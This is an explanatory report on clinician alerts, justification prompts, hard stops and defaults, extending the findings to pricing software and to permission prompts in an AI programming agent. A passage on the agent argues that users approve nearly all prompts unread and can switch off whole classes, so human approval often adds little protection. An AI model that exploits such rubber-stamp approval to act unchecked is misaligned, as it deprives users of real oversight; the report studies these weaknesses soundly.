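The reasons doctors type for colleagues to read are not much fuller than those in routine alerts. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (2022) analyses 560 reasons written for colleagues by 50 clinicians in three Chicago pilot studies, which covered opioids, drugs that are risky for older people, and the PSA and urine tests described above.

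The average entry was 28.7 characters long, a little longer than "pt has urinary frequency". Some doctors gave only a diagnosis ("anxiety") or a stock phrase such as "benefits outweigh risk", and one wrote only that they were covering for another doctor. Others gave details a colleague could use, such as "migraine unresponsive to triptans, nsaids", which records that two kinds of treatment had failed.

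Three physicians rated whether each reason showed that the order was appropriate. They classed 65% as uncertain and had to discuss 70% before settling on a rating. They saw only the typed text, not the rest of the chart, so their ratings are weak evidence about the care itself.

Requiring a reason can have a strong effect even when the recorded reasons are short, because doctors who cancel an order leave no reason behind. In the antibiotic trial, the requirement prevented about 70 inappropriate prescriptions per 1,000 relevant visits, and doctors still wrote about 52. The record contains a reason, or a statement that there was none, only for those 52.

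Doctors may cancel an order when an alert appears, or they may remember earlier alerts and never start the order. In the opioid trial, doctors went ahead in 394 of the 447 cases where an alert appeared (88%), and they opened the accompanying list of alternatives only 13 times. Kraemer and colleagues suspect that most had made up their minds before entering the prescription. If the prompts deterred many prescriptions, it was probably because doctors never started the orders, which an alert log would not record.

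How often doctors typed a reason also varied widely among the Chicago pilots. They did so for 76% of opioid alerts, 42% of alerts about risky drugs and only 21% of alerts about unnecessary tests. The low figure for tests could mean that the prompt worked and doctors cancelled many of those orders, or that they often ignored it and left the box blank.

### Which part of the prompt matters

A justification prompt can change a doctor's decision by reminding the doctor of a guideline, by taking effort to answer, or by exposing the decision to colleagues. How often the prompt appears may also matter. The table lists what each of the main trials varied.

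| Trial | What both groups had | What only one group had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strom and colleagues | A warning | A compulsory response | No improvement |
| Meeker and colleagues | Education | Guideline, typed reason, visibility, "no justification" statement | 7.0 points fewer prescriptions |
| Persell and colleagues (2024) | Education | Harms, colleagues' habits, typed reason, visibility, "no justification" statement | 8.7 fewer PSA tests per 100 men |
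| Kraemer and colleagues | Guideline | Typed reason, visibility | Odds ratio 0.74, not significant |

Showing clinicians the guideline probably does little on its own. Persell and colleagues (2024) cite a trial by Ho and colleagues in which alerts that only stated recommendations, including one against PSA screening, did not significantly reduce overuse. They also cite a Los Angeles study in which a plain recommendation reduced PSA testing, but that study was not randomised.

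Effort doesn't convincingly explain the antibiotic result. A doctor could leave the box blank and go ahead with hardly any more work than an ordinary alert requires, but the record would then contain a sentence that looked bad. In the Chicago pilots, which used a similar sentence, doctors chose to type a reason in 64% of encounters, so many of them seem to have cared what the record contained. The compulsory response to the warfarin alert also took effort, but it had no measurable effect.

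The evidence that visibility matters is stronger but still indirect. Comparison emails added no work to an order, yet they reduced antibiotic prescribing by nearly as much as requiring a typed reason did, presumably because doctors cared how they compared. *Opioid and Naloxone Prescribing Following Insertion of Prompts in the Electronic Health Record* also suggests that being observed matters. Kaiser Permanente in Southern California added prompts to help doctors comply with a state opioid law, and opioid orders fell even for patients whom the prompts did not target. The researchers think doctors were reacting partly to the organisation's scrutiny, but they also mention the extra steps, and the law itself may have contributed.

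Doctors in the opioid trial knew that colleagues could read their reasons, yet requiring reasons made no clear difference. It made no clear difference in the ventilation trial either, though the reasons there may have felt less public. None of these trials isolated the effect of visibility. To do that, researchers would have to give every doctor the same guideline and the same box for reasons, but place the answers in the chart for only half of the doctors.

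None of them has varied how often the prompt appears, either. The antibiotic trial included about 68 relevant visits per clinician over 18 months, or fewer than four a month. Even at the original prescribing rate, each clinician would have seen less than one prompt a month for those diagnoses, while clinicians in Riyadh had to give about three reasons for every inpatient medication order. A rare prompt is easier to take seriously. But the warfarin alerts averaged about one for every two clinicians over the whole trial, and the opioid alerts fewer than one per clinician, so rarity alone is clearly not enough.

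*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, 2026) describes an ongoing trial with three groups of practices. One provides usual care, one sees a quiet flag on patients at high risk of an overdose, and one sees the flag plus prompts. To limit repetition, a prompt that a doctor has answered with a reason does not reappear for three months. The results, due by mid-2027, will show what the prompts add to the flag. They will not show the separate effect of typing a reason, because the same group also gets a prompt to prescribe naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses.

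The trials also differed in how easily a doctor could defend the order. Antibiotics for a cold are hard to justify in writing, so doctors may prefer to cancel the order. An opioid for severe pain is easier to justify, especially at practices that had already cut such prescriptions to a few per cent of visits. If this explains the results, orders that doctors keep after a prompt should be better justified than orders placed before prompts were introduced. The antibiotic trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment of acute respiratory infections*, included a plan for physicians to sort the typed reasons by whether they fitted the guideline. If the entries were as short as those in Chicago, reviewers would also need to read the patients' charts.

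## What happens when overriding is made nearly impossible?

A hard stop, which doctors can barely get past, changes far more orders than a request for a reason, but it also stops some orders that patients need. In the best-known trial, doctors did not promptly re-enter 57% of blocked orders, compared with 14% under the hospitals' usual practice. Four patients had to wait for drugs they needed, and the trial ended early. Hard stops are easiest to defend when the blocked order is almost never right and a doctor with a good reason can get an exception quickly.

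### The warfarin trial

Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, Brian Strom considers this one of the very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter. Strom, who also led the trial in which requiring a response to warfarin alerts had no measurable effect, tested a "nearly hard stop" for this combination between August 2006 and February 2007. His team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals, almost all of them doctors in training, to the nearly hard stop or to usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned anyone who ordered the two drugs together.

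HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes how the block worked. When a clinician ordered one of the drugs for a patient already on the other, or ordered both at once, the system displayed a message that it could not process the order. The clinician could get past the block by recording that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems. Anyone with a different reason had to phone the pharmacist.

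| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not re-entered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug re-entered within ten minutes | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

After adjustment, the odds that a clinician would re-enter the drug were about an eighth of those under usual practice (odds ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33).

The hospitals' ethics board first rejected the trial because it thought the block was so obviously better that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. It later approved the trial on condition that the researchers monitored patients for harm. The researchers found four patients in the blocked group whose treatment had been delayed, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system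 can delay treatment*. Strom thought the doctors had probably got distracted and never made the phone call.

The trial stopped about a month early, and the hospitals went back to relying on pharmacists' calls. Accounts differ on whether the delays hurt anyone. Penn Medicine says that none of the four patients was harmed, but Strom told HealthExec that the block had "caused harm". In an editorial on the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital was most worried about the antibiotic, which is the best drug for some serious infections. He judged that going without it was riskier for patients with those infections than taking it with warfarin. The on-screen exception covered only the prevention of *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, so a doctor treating an active infection had to make the phone call.

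### What counted as success

In the trial's main measure, an order counted as a "desired response" if nobody re-entered it within ten minutes. That included cases where a doctor chose a safer antibiotic, but also cases where a doctor meant to phone the pharmacist and forgot, so the four delayed treatments are presumably among the 111 successes. In the control group, if a pharmacist persuaded a doctor to change the order half an hour later, the change would not have counted. The gap of 44 percentage points therefore probably overstates the difference in what patients received.

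Hospital administrators may judge alerts similarly. In the interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators called an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to safety events. The clinicians who received the alerts wanted them to improve decisions and patient outcomes.

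The block also stopped whichever drug the doctor ordered second, which was not necessarily the one that needed replacing. In both groups, about 94% of the re-entered orders were for warfarin alone. Some of those patients may have needed warfarin and a different antibiotic, but the software blocked the warfarin.

Doctors don't seem to have learnt from the block to avoid the combination, either. If they had, the blocked group should have had a lower alert rate. It had 4.6 alerts per 100 orders for the two drugs, compared with 3.2 in the control group.

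### Forty-four orders against two delays

The trial's results can be put in terms of 100 alerts:

- Additional orders prevented: 57.2 − 13.5 = 43.7
- Delayed treatments: 4 / 194 × 100 = 2.1

That is one delay for every 21 additional orders prevented. This estimate is based on only four delays, so allowing for chance alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about one delay per 8 orders prevented to one per 80.

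Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the rule is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *r* be the share of stopped orders that were wrong, *H* the average harm when a wrong order goes through and *D* the average harm when the software stops a right one. Blocking does more good than harm if

*r* × *H* > (1 − *r*) × *D*

A fast exception route reduces the right-hand side. If a share *e* of the doctors with a right order get through promptly, the condition becomes

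*r* × *H* > (1 − *r*) × (1 − *e*) × *D*

The table shows how often the rule has to be right for a block to break even.

| Harm from stopping a right order, compared with letting a wrong one through | No exceptions | Fast exception for 90% of right orders |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 9% |
| Four times as great | 80% | 29% |
| Nine times as great | 90% | 47% |

The real thresholds are somewhat higher, because exceptions take staff time and some doctors will use them for wrong orders. Most interaction alerts are poor candidates for a hard stop. In the study of older primary care patients, only one alert in eleven justified action before the next visit, a rate that would just break even in the most favourable cell of the table.

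The warfarin rule was much better than that. If the two delays were the only mistakes among the 44 additional orders prevented, the rule was right about 95% of the time. Blocking would then be worthwhile unless stopping a correct order did more than 19 times as much harm as allowing a wrong one.

That limit is easier to reach than it sounds, because many patients who take both drugs never have a serious bleed. Suppose the combination causes a serious bleed in 2% of patients (an invented figure). If 40% of delays caused equally serious harm, the average delay would be 20 times as harmful as the average wrong order. The 95% figure is also probably too high. About 300 patients a year at the two hospitals still received both drugs after the trial, sometimes for good reasons, so some of the orders that doctors abandoned may have been right too.

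### Better results and false data

Powers and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 studies of hard stops. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, between 79% and 88% of studies reported an improvement, depending on whether they measured processes or outcomes. In a finer breakdown, 11 of the 15 studies that measured how care was delivered found an improvement, but only half of those that measured patients' health did. The improvements included fewer allergic reactions to drugs and fewer unnecessary scans for back pain.

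Four studies compared hard stops directly with soft stops, and hard stops did better in three. In the fourth, on renewing orders to restrain patients, both kinds of alert improved ordering and neither did better than the other.

None of the studies compared how often the two kinds of alert led to adverse events, so the review can't show whether the delays in Philadelphia were unusual. Softer alerts can also cause harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions a study in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten antibiotic courses in heart surgery.

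Ten of the studies in Powers's review reported what users thought, and in three of them users responded poorly to the hard stop and found ways around it. One hospital required users of a clinical-note template to enter the purpose of chemotherapy. Users avoided the template, and the purpose appeared in the records no more often than before. In another study, the researchers suspected users were entering false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. In the third, doctors took the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment and left inaccurate, contradictory records.

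A false value can do more damage than an override, which leaves the record correct and shows that the doctor disagreed with the alert. The false value misleads the next clinician, makes any other alert that uses the same data unreliable, and looks like compliance in the log.

Users were happier where hospitals had involved them in the design, revised it several times and responded quickly to complaints. One study attributed good acceptance of the hard stop to how rarely it appeared. PSNet's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds in the acute care* reports that the Institute for Safe Medication Practices advises hospitals to include physicians and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops so that staff have less reason to work around them.

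### Blocking laboratory tests

Several recent studies concern tests for *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that can cause dangerous diarrhoea. People can carry it without being ill, and laxatives also cause diarrhoea, so a positive test in a patient taking laxatives may lead to antibiotics for an infection the patient doesn't have.

*Head-to-Head Comparison of "Soft Stop" and "Hard Stop" alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York hospital that tried both. The soft stop was an alert advising doctors not to test patients on laxatives, and for six months a physician contacted everyone who ignored it. The hospital's standardised infection rate did not change during the soft stop, but it fell after the hospital introduced a hard stop that blocked all such tests.

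This does not show that fewer patients became ill. American hospitals have to report positive tests and face financial penalties if they have too many, so a hospital can improve its reported rate just by testing less or changing the test. *Three stages of laboratory stewardship in improving appropriate Clostridioides difficile testing* (Wang, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) describes two small Michigan hospitals that began to require a second, stricter test to confirm positive results. Reported hospital-onset infections fell by 95%, although the change had no detectable effect on the number of patients tested.

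The Michigan hospitals had earlier tried two ways of reducing testing. They began with what they called a hard stop, but a doctor could get past it by confirming on screen that the patient had had at least three loose stools in 24 hours without laxatives. Testing fell by 28%, then rose by an estimated 6% a month. At that rate, the reduction would have vanished within six months:

0.72 × 1.06⁶ ≈ 1.02

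The rise is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0% to 13% a month. The hospitals then required approval from an infectious disease physician for any test after a patient's third day in hospital, and testing fell by a further 42%. A physician was on call for these requests day and night, a considerable commitment for a hospital system with only three such specialists.

An approval rule does not guarantee that doctors will ask for approval. At the University of North Carolina's medical center, an ordinary alert had failed to reduce *C. difficile* testing, so in 2022 the hospital required a specialist to approve any test that departed from guidelines. Doughman, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing*, followed 85 such orders:

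| What happened | Orders |
|---|---|
| Specialist approved the test | 33 |
| Specialist refused the test | 20 |
| Doctor got approval elsewhere or from nobody | 32 |

Only 20 of the 85 orders were refused. The specialists approved 62% of the requests they saw, so the guideline was often a poor fit for the patients whose doctors asked. Bypassing fell from 53% of these orders in the first month to 33% in the sixth. During that time, a senior doctor emailed many of those responsible to ask why, and some had not known about the rule.

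The total number of tests fell by 175 compared with the same months of the previous year. Only 20 patients were refused a test, so if the hard stop caused the fall, it did so mostly by discouraging doctors from ordering tests. None of those 20 later needed treatment for *C. difficile*, but with so few patients, the true rate of needing treatment could still be as high as about one in seven.

A hospital in Massachusetts made approval easier to get. Rader, Philip and colleagues (2026) describe an alert with a link to a chat group where doctors could ask for approval. The hard stop ran only on weekdays from 7 a.m. to 5 p.m., so doctors working at night never had to wait for approval. The abstract appears online under the title of an unrelated study, *Influenza Positivity in Acute Myocardial Infarction Compared With Other Emergency Department Diagnoses*.

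The Massachusetts alert appeared 432 times, and 79 tests followed. These counts make the block look stricter than it was, because the alerts concerned only 214 patients and many must have been repeats. Twenty of the 79 tests were positive. Some of those patients may have carried the bacterium without being ill from it, but a rule with no exceptions might have denied others a diagnosis they needed.

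None of these studies had a control group. The differences between soft and hard stops within each hospital are large enough to take seriously, but whether refusing a test is safe remains much less certain than how hard stops affect the number of tests.

### When a hard stop is defensible

Strom's example of a suitable hard stop is one that blocks orders for isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, when the patient is pregnant. Even if the rule is occasionally wrong, it does little harm because acne treatment can wait.

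*Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* cites work by Procop and colleagues, who required doctors to phone the laboratory to duplicate any of more than 1,200 tests. Doctors made the call for only 3% of the blocked orders. The hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, not counting the doctors' time on the phone. The low call rate suggests that most of the duplicates were unnecessary, although some doctors may have decided that a useful test was not worth a phone call.

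Alberta's laboratories went further and cancelled repeat tests automatically. Many antibodies remain in the blood for decades, so a test that has already found them seldom needs repeating. *Reducing inappropriate infectious disease serology tests through the use of decision support* (Weyant, Zelyas and colleagues, 2026) reports 90,749 cancellations in a year, or about 5% of the tests covered. The designers wrote exceptions into the rules for cases such as organ donors, so doctors ordering those tests did not have to ask anyone. The team still had to correct one rule late in the study year, narrowing it so that it cancelled a hepatitis B test only if the earlier positive result was more than six months old.

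The Alberta results also suggest that a hard stop is often unnecessary when a rule is this reliable. Doctors who ordered on screen got an alert with the date of the earlier result. They could override it, but did so for only 146 of 23,053 alerts (0.6%). Automatic cancellation was useful mainly because many orders arrived on paper, where no alert could appear. A hospital considering a hard stop should therefore first try a soft stop that is right almost every time, and block the order only if doctors still override it and the resulting harm is serious.

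If the software does block the order, the exception has to work for a doctor who is busy and easily distracted. In Philadelphia, a blocked order didn't go through until the doctor remembered to phone. The software could instead hold the order and notify the pharmacist, who would then call the doctor. The pharmacist would keep much of the role they have in the hospitals' usual practice, and a patient would no longer go untreated for three days because a doctor forgot to call.

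## Which findings should hold outside hospitals?

Whether a hospital finding applies to other software depends largely on which choice lets the user continue working. A doctor can continue by overriding an alert, and a programmer can continue by approving an AI agent's command. Rejecting a recommended price usually adds work, because someone then has to choose a different one. Inattention should therefore raise override rates in hospitals and approval rates for agents, but lower the rate at which managers override prices. Defaults also influence choices in many other fields, but the size of the effect varies too much for a figure from one field to predict another well.

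### Three kinds of screen

| | Clinical alert | Price recommendation | Agent's permission prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose proposal is on screen | The clinician's, with a warning from the software | The software's | The agent's |
| What happens if the user does nothing | The order waits | The old price stays or the new one takes effect, depending on the system | The action waits |
| Which click lets work continue | Override | Accept | Approve |
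| Who must explain | In many systems, the clinician who overrides | The manager who rejects or changes the price, if anyone | Usually nobody |

The agent column is based on Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that new sessions on several subscription plans start in a mode where an automated check, rather than the user, reviews most actions. People who work in manual mode still get prompts. According to Anthropic, a typical prompt offers four options, three of which let the work continue: yes, yes without asking again about similar commands, yes with a switch to the automatic mode, and no. Anthropic also describes a setting that automatically refuses any action that would otherwise prompt the user, so the agent doesn't always wait for an answer.

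Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in all three settings click whatever lets them continue on 95 of every 100 screens, without reading them. The hospital will record an override rate of 95%, the pricing firm an override rate of 5%, and the agent's developer an approval rate of 95%. Everyone has behaved the same way, but a reader might conclude that doctors distrust their software while managers and programmers trust theirs.

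Inattention has different consequences outside hospitals. An inattentive doctor ends up with the order they had already chosen, so a trained person has considered it at least once. A manager or programmer who isn't paying attention ends up with something the software produced, which possibly nobody has considered.

A recommended price also resembles the pre-filled tablet count on a prescription, since both are numbers that the user can accept or replace. A busy manager will adopt a new price by doing nothing if it takes effect automatically, but may leave hundreds of recommendations unused if the old price stays until someone accepts the new one.

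### Six predictions

1. A preset value shifts the average by a fraction of its own change. In the Californian opioid trial, each tablet added to the default added 0.08 to 0.19 tablets to the average prescription. If pricing software raises a recommendation by $10, the average price charged should rise by less than $10. Most permission prompts contain no quantity, so for agents this applies only to settings such as a preset spending limit.

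2. Users clear frequent, mostly needless prompts with whichever click continues the work. Clinicians override 80% to 90% of drug-interaction alerts, most of which require no action. People using agents should approve almost everything, and the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for Claude Code fits this. Managers with long lists of recommended prices should accept most of them, provided that accepting is the quickest way through the list.

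3. A compulsory reason that nobody reads fills with stock phrases and changes few decisions. In Riyadh, only about one override in 1,000 came with a legible explanation. The evidence on decisions is thinner, because the warfarin trial that found no benefit tested a compulsory response, not a reason field.

4. A reason that colleagues or superiors will read discourages the choice it is attached to, while the requirement is in force. The antibiotic prompt worked this way, and most of its advantage disappeared after its removal. A similar prompt for opioids had no clear effect, so this is the least certain of the six. Pricing software that asks for a reason attaches it to rejecting the price, which should push managers towards the recommendation even when it is wrong. A developer could instead attach a reason to approving an agent's riskiest actions, and approvals should then fall.

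5. Heavy friction stops justified departures along with unjustified ones. When two Philadelphia hospitals all but blocked a dangerous drug combination, four patients had to wait for drugs they needed. A retailer that makes local managers phone head office before changing a price should lose some good corrections as well as bad ones. A rule that bars an agent from deleting files should block some deletions that the user wanted.

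6. Acceptance and override rates do not show whether users judged well. In one hospital's intensive care units, overrides of kidney alerts became more common while wrong overrides became rarer. This is close to a point of arithmetic and should hold anywhere. A manager who accepts 95% of prices may have checked each one or none.

A firm could test the prediction that managers mostly take the easiest route by changing what happens when they don't respond. Half of its managers would get prices that take effect unless they object, and the other half would get the same prices but have to accept each one. Both groups should adopt about the same share if managers weigh every price, but the first group should adopt far more if they mostly do whatever is easiest.

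### Defaults in other fields

Researchers have tested defaults much more widely than alerts or reason fields. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 datasets that compared people who had to opt in with people who had to opt out. Opt-out defaults raised uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, this was about 27 percentage points. The effect was positive and statistically significant in 46 datasets, not significant in ten, and significantly negative in two.

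The 27-point gap is between two opposite defaults, so a firm that adds a default to a blank field should expect a smaller effect. Suppose half of users would pick an option if they had to choose without a default, and defaults for and against it moved that share equally. Adding a default for the option would then raise the share by 27 / 2 = 13.5 points.

Jachimowicz and colleagues also found larger effects when a default looked like a recommendation from someone the user trusts, or like the status quo. They found no sign that effort mattered, whereas saved effort best explained the results of the opioid studies. These findings may not conflict, because Jachimowicz and colleagues relied on two raters to judge the probable mechanism from each study's design, and few of those studies varied how hard it was to change the default. Whether effort matters is important for pricing software because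 a manager who distrusts the recommendation might still accept it to save time.

Published averages may also be too high, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) estimated an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations for defaults. For nudges in general (changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open), they estimated 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. They also expected about 15% of nudges to backfire.

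Two groups of critics reanalysed the data. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) cut the overall average effect from 0.43 to 0.04. Their adjusted estimate for the group of techniques that includes defaults was 0.12 (interval 0 to 0.43), and they called the evidence undecided. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, that estimate rose to 0.23, and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one.

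In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) found overall average effects between −0.01 and 0.08, but named defaults as an exception to their pessimism about nudges. They based that exception on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it is not independent support for defaults.

An average near zero can still hide many effective interventions. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the critics' models assume a symmetrical bell curve of true effects, which forces them to infer many unpublished negative results. The model used by Maier and colleagues also implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 around its average of 0.04. On those figures, the share of nudges with a true effect above 0.2 would be

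P(Z > (0.2 − 0.04) / 0.3) ≈ 30%

So even the sceptical model leaves room for defaults to work well, though it can't confirm that they do.

Large government trials provide little evidence about defaults, though their results are often cited against nudges in general. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, found that nudges raised uptake by an average of 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, but by 1.4 points in 126 trials run by two American government teams. They excluded default changes from the comparison, and the government teams could seldom make such changes. Most of the nudges tested were reminders, simpler letters and comparisons with other people.

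The gap gives more reason for caution about prompts and messages. In the published version, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of it to selective publication, made worse by small samples. In *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025) found that the average effect across 269 meta-analyses similarly fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after adjustment. A firm that copies a successful justification prompt from a journal article should probably expect a smaller effect than the article reports.

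### Savings and taxi tips

American retirement plans provide some of the best evidence on defaults used at scale. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (*Smaller than We Thought?*, 2024) studied nine firms that began automatically enrolling new employees, automatically raising their contributions each year, or both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

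Extrapolating from first-year contributions gives a gain in saving of 2.6% of income, assuming that 85% of employees would accept the automatic increases. The full estimate was 0.6%, partly because employees who had not been enrolled automatically caught up by raising their own contributions. Many people also left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and leavers withdrew 42% of their balances in cash.

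Acceptance of the automatic increases also fell over time. In a larger group of 21 firms, 43% of employees accepted the increase on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. In the Bronx, by contrast, the effect of the 10-tablet default lasted 18 months. The difference is likely because a doctor who changes the tablet count changes only one prescription, and the next form shows 10 again, whereas an employee who opts out can stay out. The option to stop an agent from asking about similar commands works more like the pension opt-out, because one click removes many later prompts.

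Taxi tips provide a test with prices in the ordinary sense. Hoover (2020), in *Asking for Too Much?*, used differences between the payment screens in New York taxis to estimate what happened when the suggested tips rose by five percentage points. The average tip rose by about $0.57. On a $15 fare, five points are worth $0.75, so the tip would have moved by about three-quarters as much as the suggestion. For the fraction to be as low as the 0.19 in the opioid trial, the average fare would have to be

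$0.57 / (0.05 × 0.19) = $60

Few taxi rides within the city cost that much. The prediction that the average moves by a fraction of the change in the default therefore still holds, but the fraction seems to be much larger for tips than for opioids. Passengers choose between a few buttons and probably care little about 50 cents, while doctors often already have a specific number of tablets in mind.

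A suggestion can also be so high that people reject it. In *Default Tips*, Haggag and Paci (2014) analysed more than 13 million New York taxi rides and found that higher suggested tips increased the share of passengers who left no tip by card. Managers could likewise reject pricing software's recommendations that are far from what they consider reasonable, and the average price would then move less than expected from a small trial.

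### What could break the comparison

Doctors can be sued or disciplined over an injury to a patient, and a written reason may be used as evidence against them. A manager who sets a bad price usually answers to a superior, and a programmer who approves a destructive command may lose only their own files. Requiring a reason that others can read might therefore discourage overrides less outside hospitals. In pricing, it might instead discourage them more, because the superior who reads the reasons may also decide the manager's pay.

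Experts should be harder to influence, and the taxi data offer some support. When suggested tips rose, New York residents raised their tips less than other passengers did, according to the University of Michigan. An experienced manager who knows the local market may also be influenced less. A doctor who dismisses an alert from habit at least knows something about the drugs, but someone who uses a programming agent and can't program has little basis for judging a command, so their approval adds hardly any protection.

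Time pressure could matter as much as knowledge. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) reports four experiments in which short decision times made people more likely to accept a default. A manager who reviews prices once a week may therefore be less affected by defaults than a doctor between patients or a programmer interrupted mid-task.

Users can learn which prompts to take seriously only if they find out when they were wrong. Doctors seldom do, since few drug interactions cause an injury, and another clinic may treat the patients who are injured. Managers using pricing software see sales within days, but not what they would have sold at another price. A programmer using an AI agent will quickly notice a deleted project but may not notice a leaked password for months. Users might therefore become careful about deletions while continuing to approve risky uploads.

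The person who complies with the software is not always the one who benefits. An interaction alert protects the patient but takes up the doctor's time. A price recommendation is meant to raise the firm's profit, but a manager paid by sales volume may earn less if the price rises, and so has a reason to reject it. An AI agent's user wants the task finished but may also suffer if it goes wrong, which should encourage care with commands that look dangerous. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults worked less well when people distrusted the intentions of whoever had set them. A manager who suspects that the software favors head office over the branch may therefore override it more often, even if the recommended prices are good.

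A Claude Code user can also turn off a whole class of prompts from within a prompt, whereas a doctor who is tired of an alert has to persuade the hospital to change it. The remaining Claude Code prompts go to users who chose to keep them and concern commands those users have not exempted. An approval rate based on these prompts leaves out every action users allowed in advance.

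## What do the findings predict for pricing software?

The hospital findings predict that managers will do whatever takes the least effort with a recommended price, and that they will accept more prices, including wrong ones, if rejecting them becomes harder. Field evidence supports parts of both predictions. Managers at nine hotels left most recommendations unused, but when they did change a price, they usually copied the recommendation. The online retailer Zalando blocked its managers' overrides, which stopped profitable ones as well as costly ones. None of the field studies tested requiring managers to give a reason for rejecting a price.

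### What a reason field should do

In the antibiotic trial, the software prompted clinicians for a reason only when a prescription was probably a mistake. Pricing software that prompts for a reason usually does so whenever a manager rejects a price, whether or not the price is right.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software recommends 100 prices and 20 of them are wrong. A manager overrides 25 prices, correcting 15 wrong ones and making 10 right ones wrong. The firm then requires the manager to give a reason for each override, which a regional director will read. The table shows two ways the manager might respond.

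| | No reason required | Manager drops 40% of all overrides | Manager drops 20% of good overrides and 60% of bad ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices accepted | 75 | 85 | 84 |
| Wrong prices accepted | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| Right prices changed | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Total mistakes | 15 | 17 | 12 |

Acceptance rises by about the same amount in both cases, but mistakes rise in one and fall in the other, so the firm couldn't tell from acceptance alone whether requiring a reason for overrides had helped. Whether it helps depends largely on how easily a manager can defend a good override in writing. A manager who knows that a local festival has been cancelled can say so in a few words, while one who has noticed guests hesitating on the phone may be just as right but have little to write down.

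### Hotels where doing nothing kept the old price

In *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) studied nine family-run hotels over about 14 months. The software showed managers the current and recommended price for each room type and arrival date. If a manager did nothing, the old price stayed. Managers could accept a set of recommendations with one click, but to set any other price they had to open another screen and type it in.

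Managers largely did what took the least effort. They changed a price about once every 35 days, although the recommendation changed about once a week. When they changed a price that had matched an earlier recommendation, they set it to exactly the new recommendation 84% of the time, and 95% of the time if the recommendation had moved by more than 10%. Across all price changes, the hotels copied the recommendation 67% of the time on average.

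The same behaviour can produce very different acceptance rates. Over 35 days, a manager would get about five new recommendations for a room and change its price once. Counting every recommendation, the acceptance rate is roughly

0.84 / 5 ≈ 17%

A software company could therefore advertise 84% acceptance while a critic reported 17%, and neither figure would show whether the prices were good.

Garcia and colleagues also modeled the managers' decisions. Their model suggests managers could have supplied at least two-thirds of the information needed to find the right price, but seldom took the time to use what they knew. In the model, the existing arrangement avoided only 1% to 3% of the profit lost by never changing prices, while letting the software set every price would have avoided 4% to 36%, mainly because prices would have changed more often. No hotel in the study tried this, so the gain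 depends on the model's assumptions.

The model also suggests that the software company exaggerated recommended price changes by about 20% to get managers to act. If the data justified a $10 increase, the software would recommend $12, and a manager who copied the recommendation would raise the price too much. This estimate assumes that the company chose the exaggeration that earned hotels the most. If the estimate is right, a recommended price can be wrong because the software's designer expects people to ignore it.

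### Zalando's blocked overrides

At Zalando, the algorithm's price takes effect unless a manager overrides it, and overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices. Hotel managers also left most prices alone, but at the hotels that kept the old prices in place. This contrast fits the prediction that people tend to stay with the default, although the two businesses differ in many other ways.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomised experiments in which Zalando blocked overrides. The block is the closest pricing equivalent of a hard stop, although managers could not request an exception.

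Their first experiment covered 32,897 products in 12 countries for 15 days. It included only the worse half of proposed overrides, which the company ranked by comparing the expected profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's. Blocking these overrides raised prices by 30%, cut sales by 65% and raised profit by 237%. The profit increase is so large partly because baseline profit was probably small, since some of these products made a profit and others a loss with the overrides in place.

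The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every override. Among products that managers had tried to reprice, prices rose by 14% and revenue fell by 38%, but profit did not change significantly on average. Blocking the half of the overrides with the better forecasts reduced profit. Blocking the other half seemed to increase it, though this time the increase was not statistically significant.

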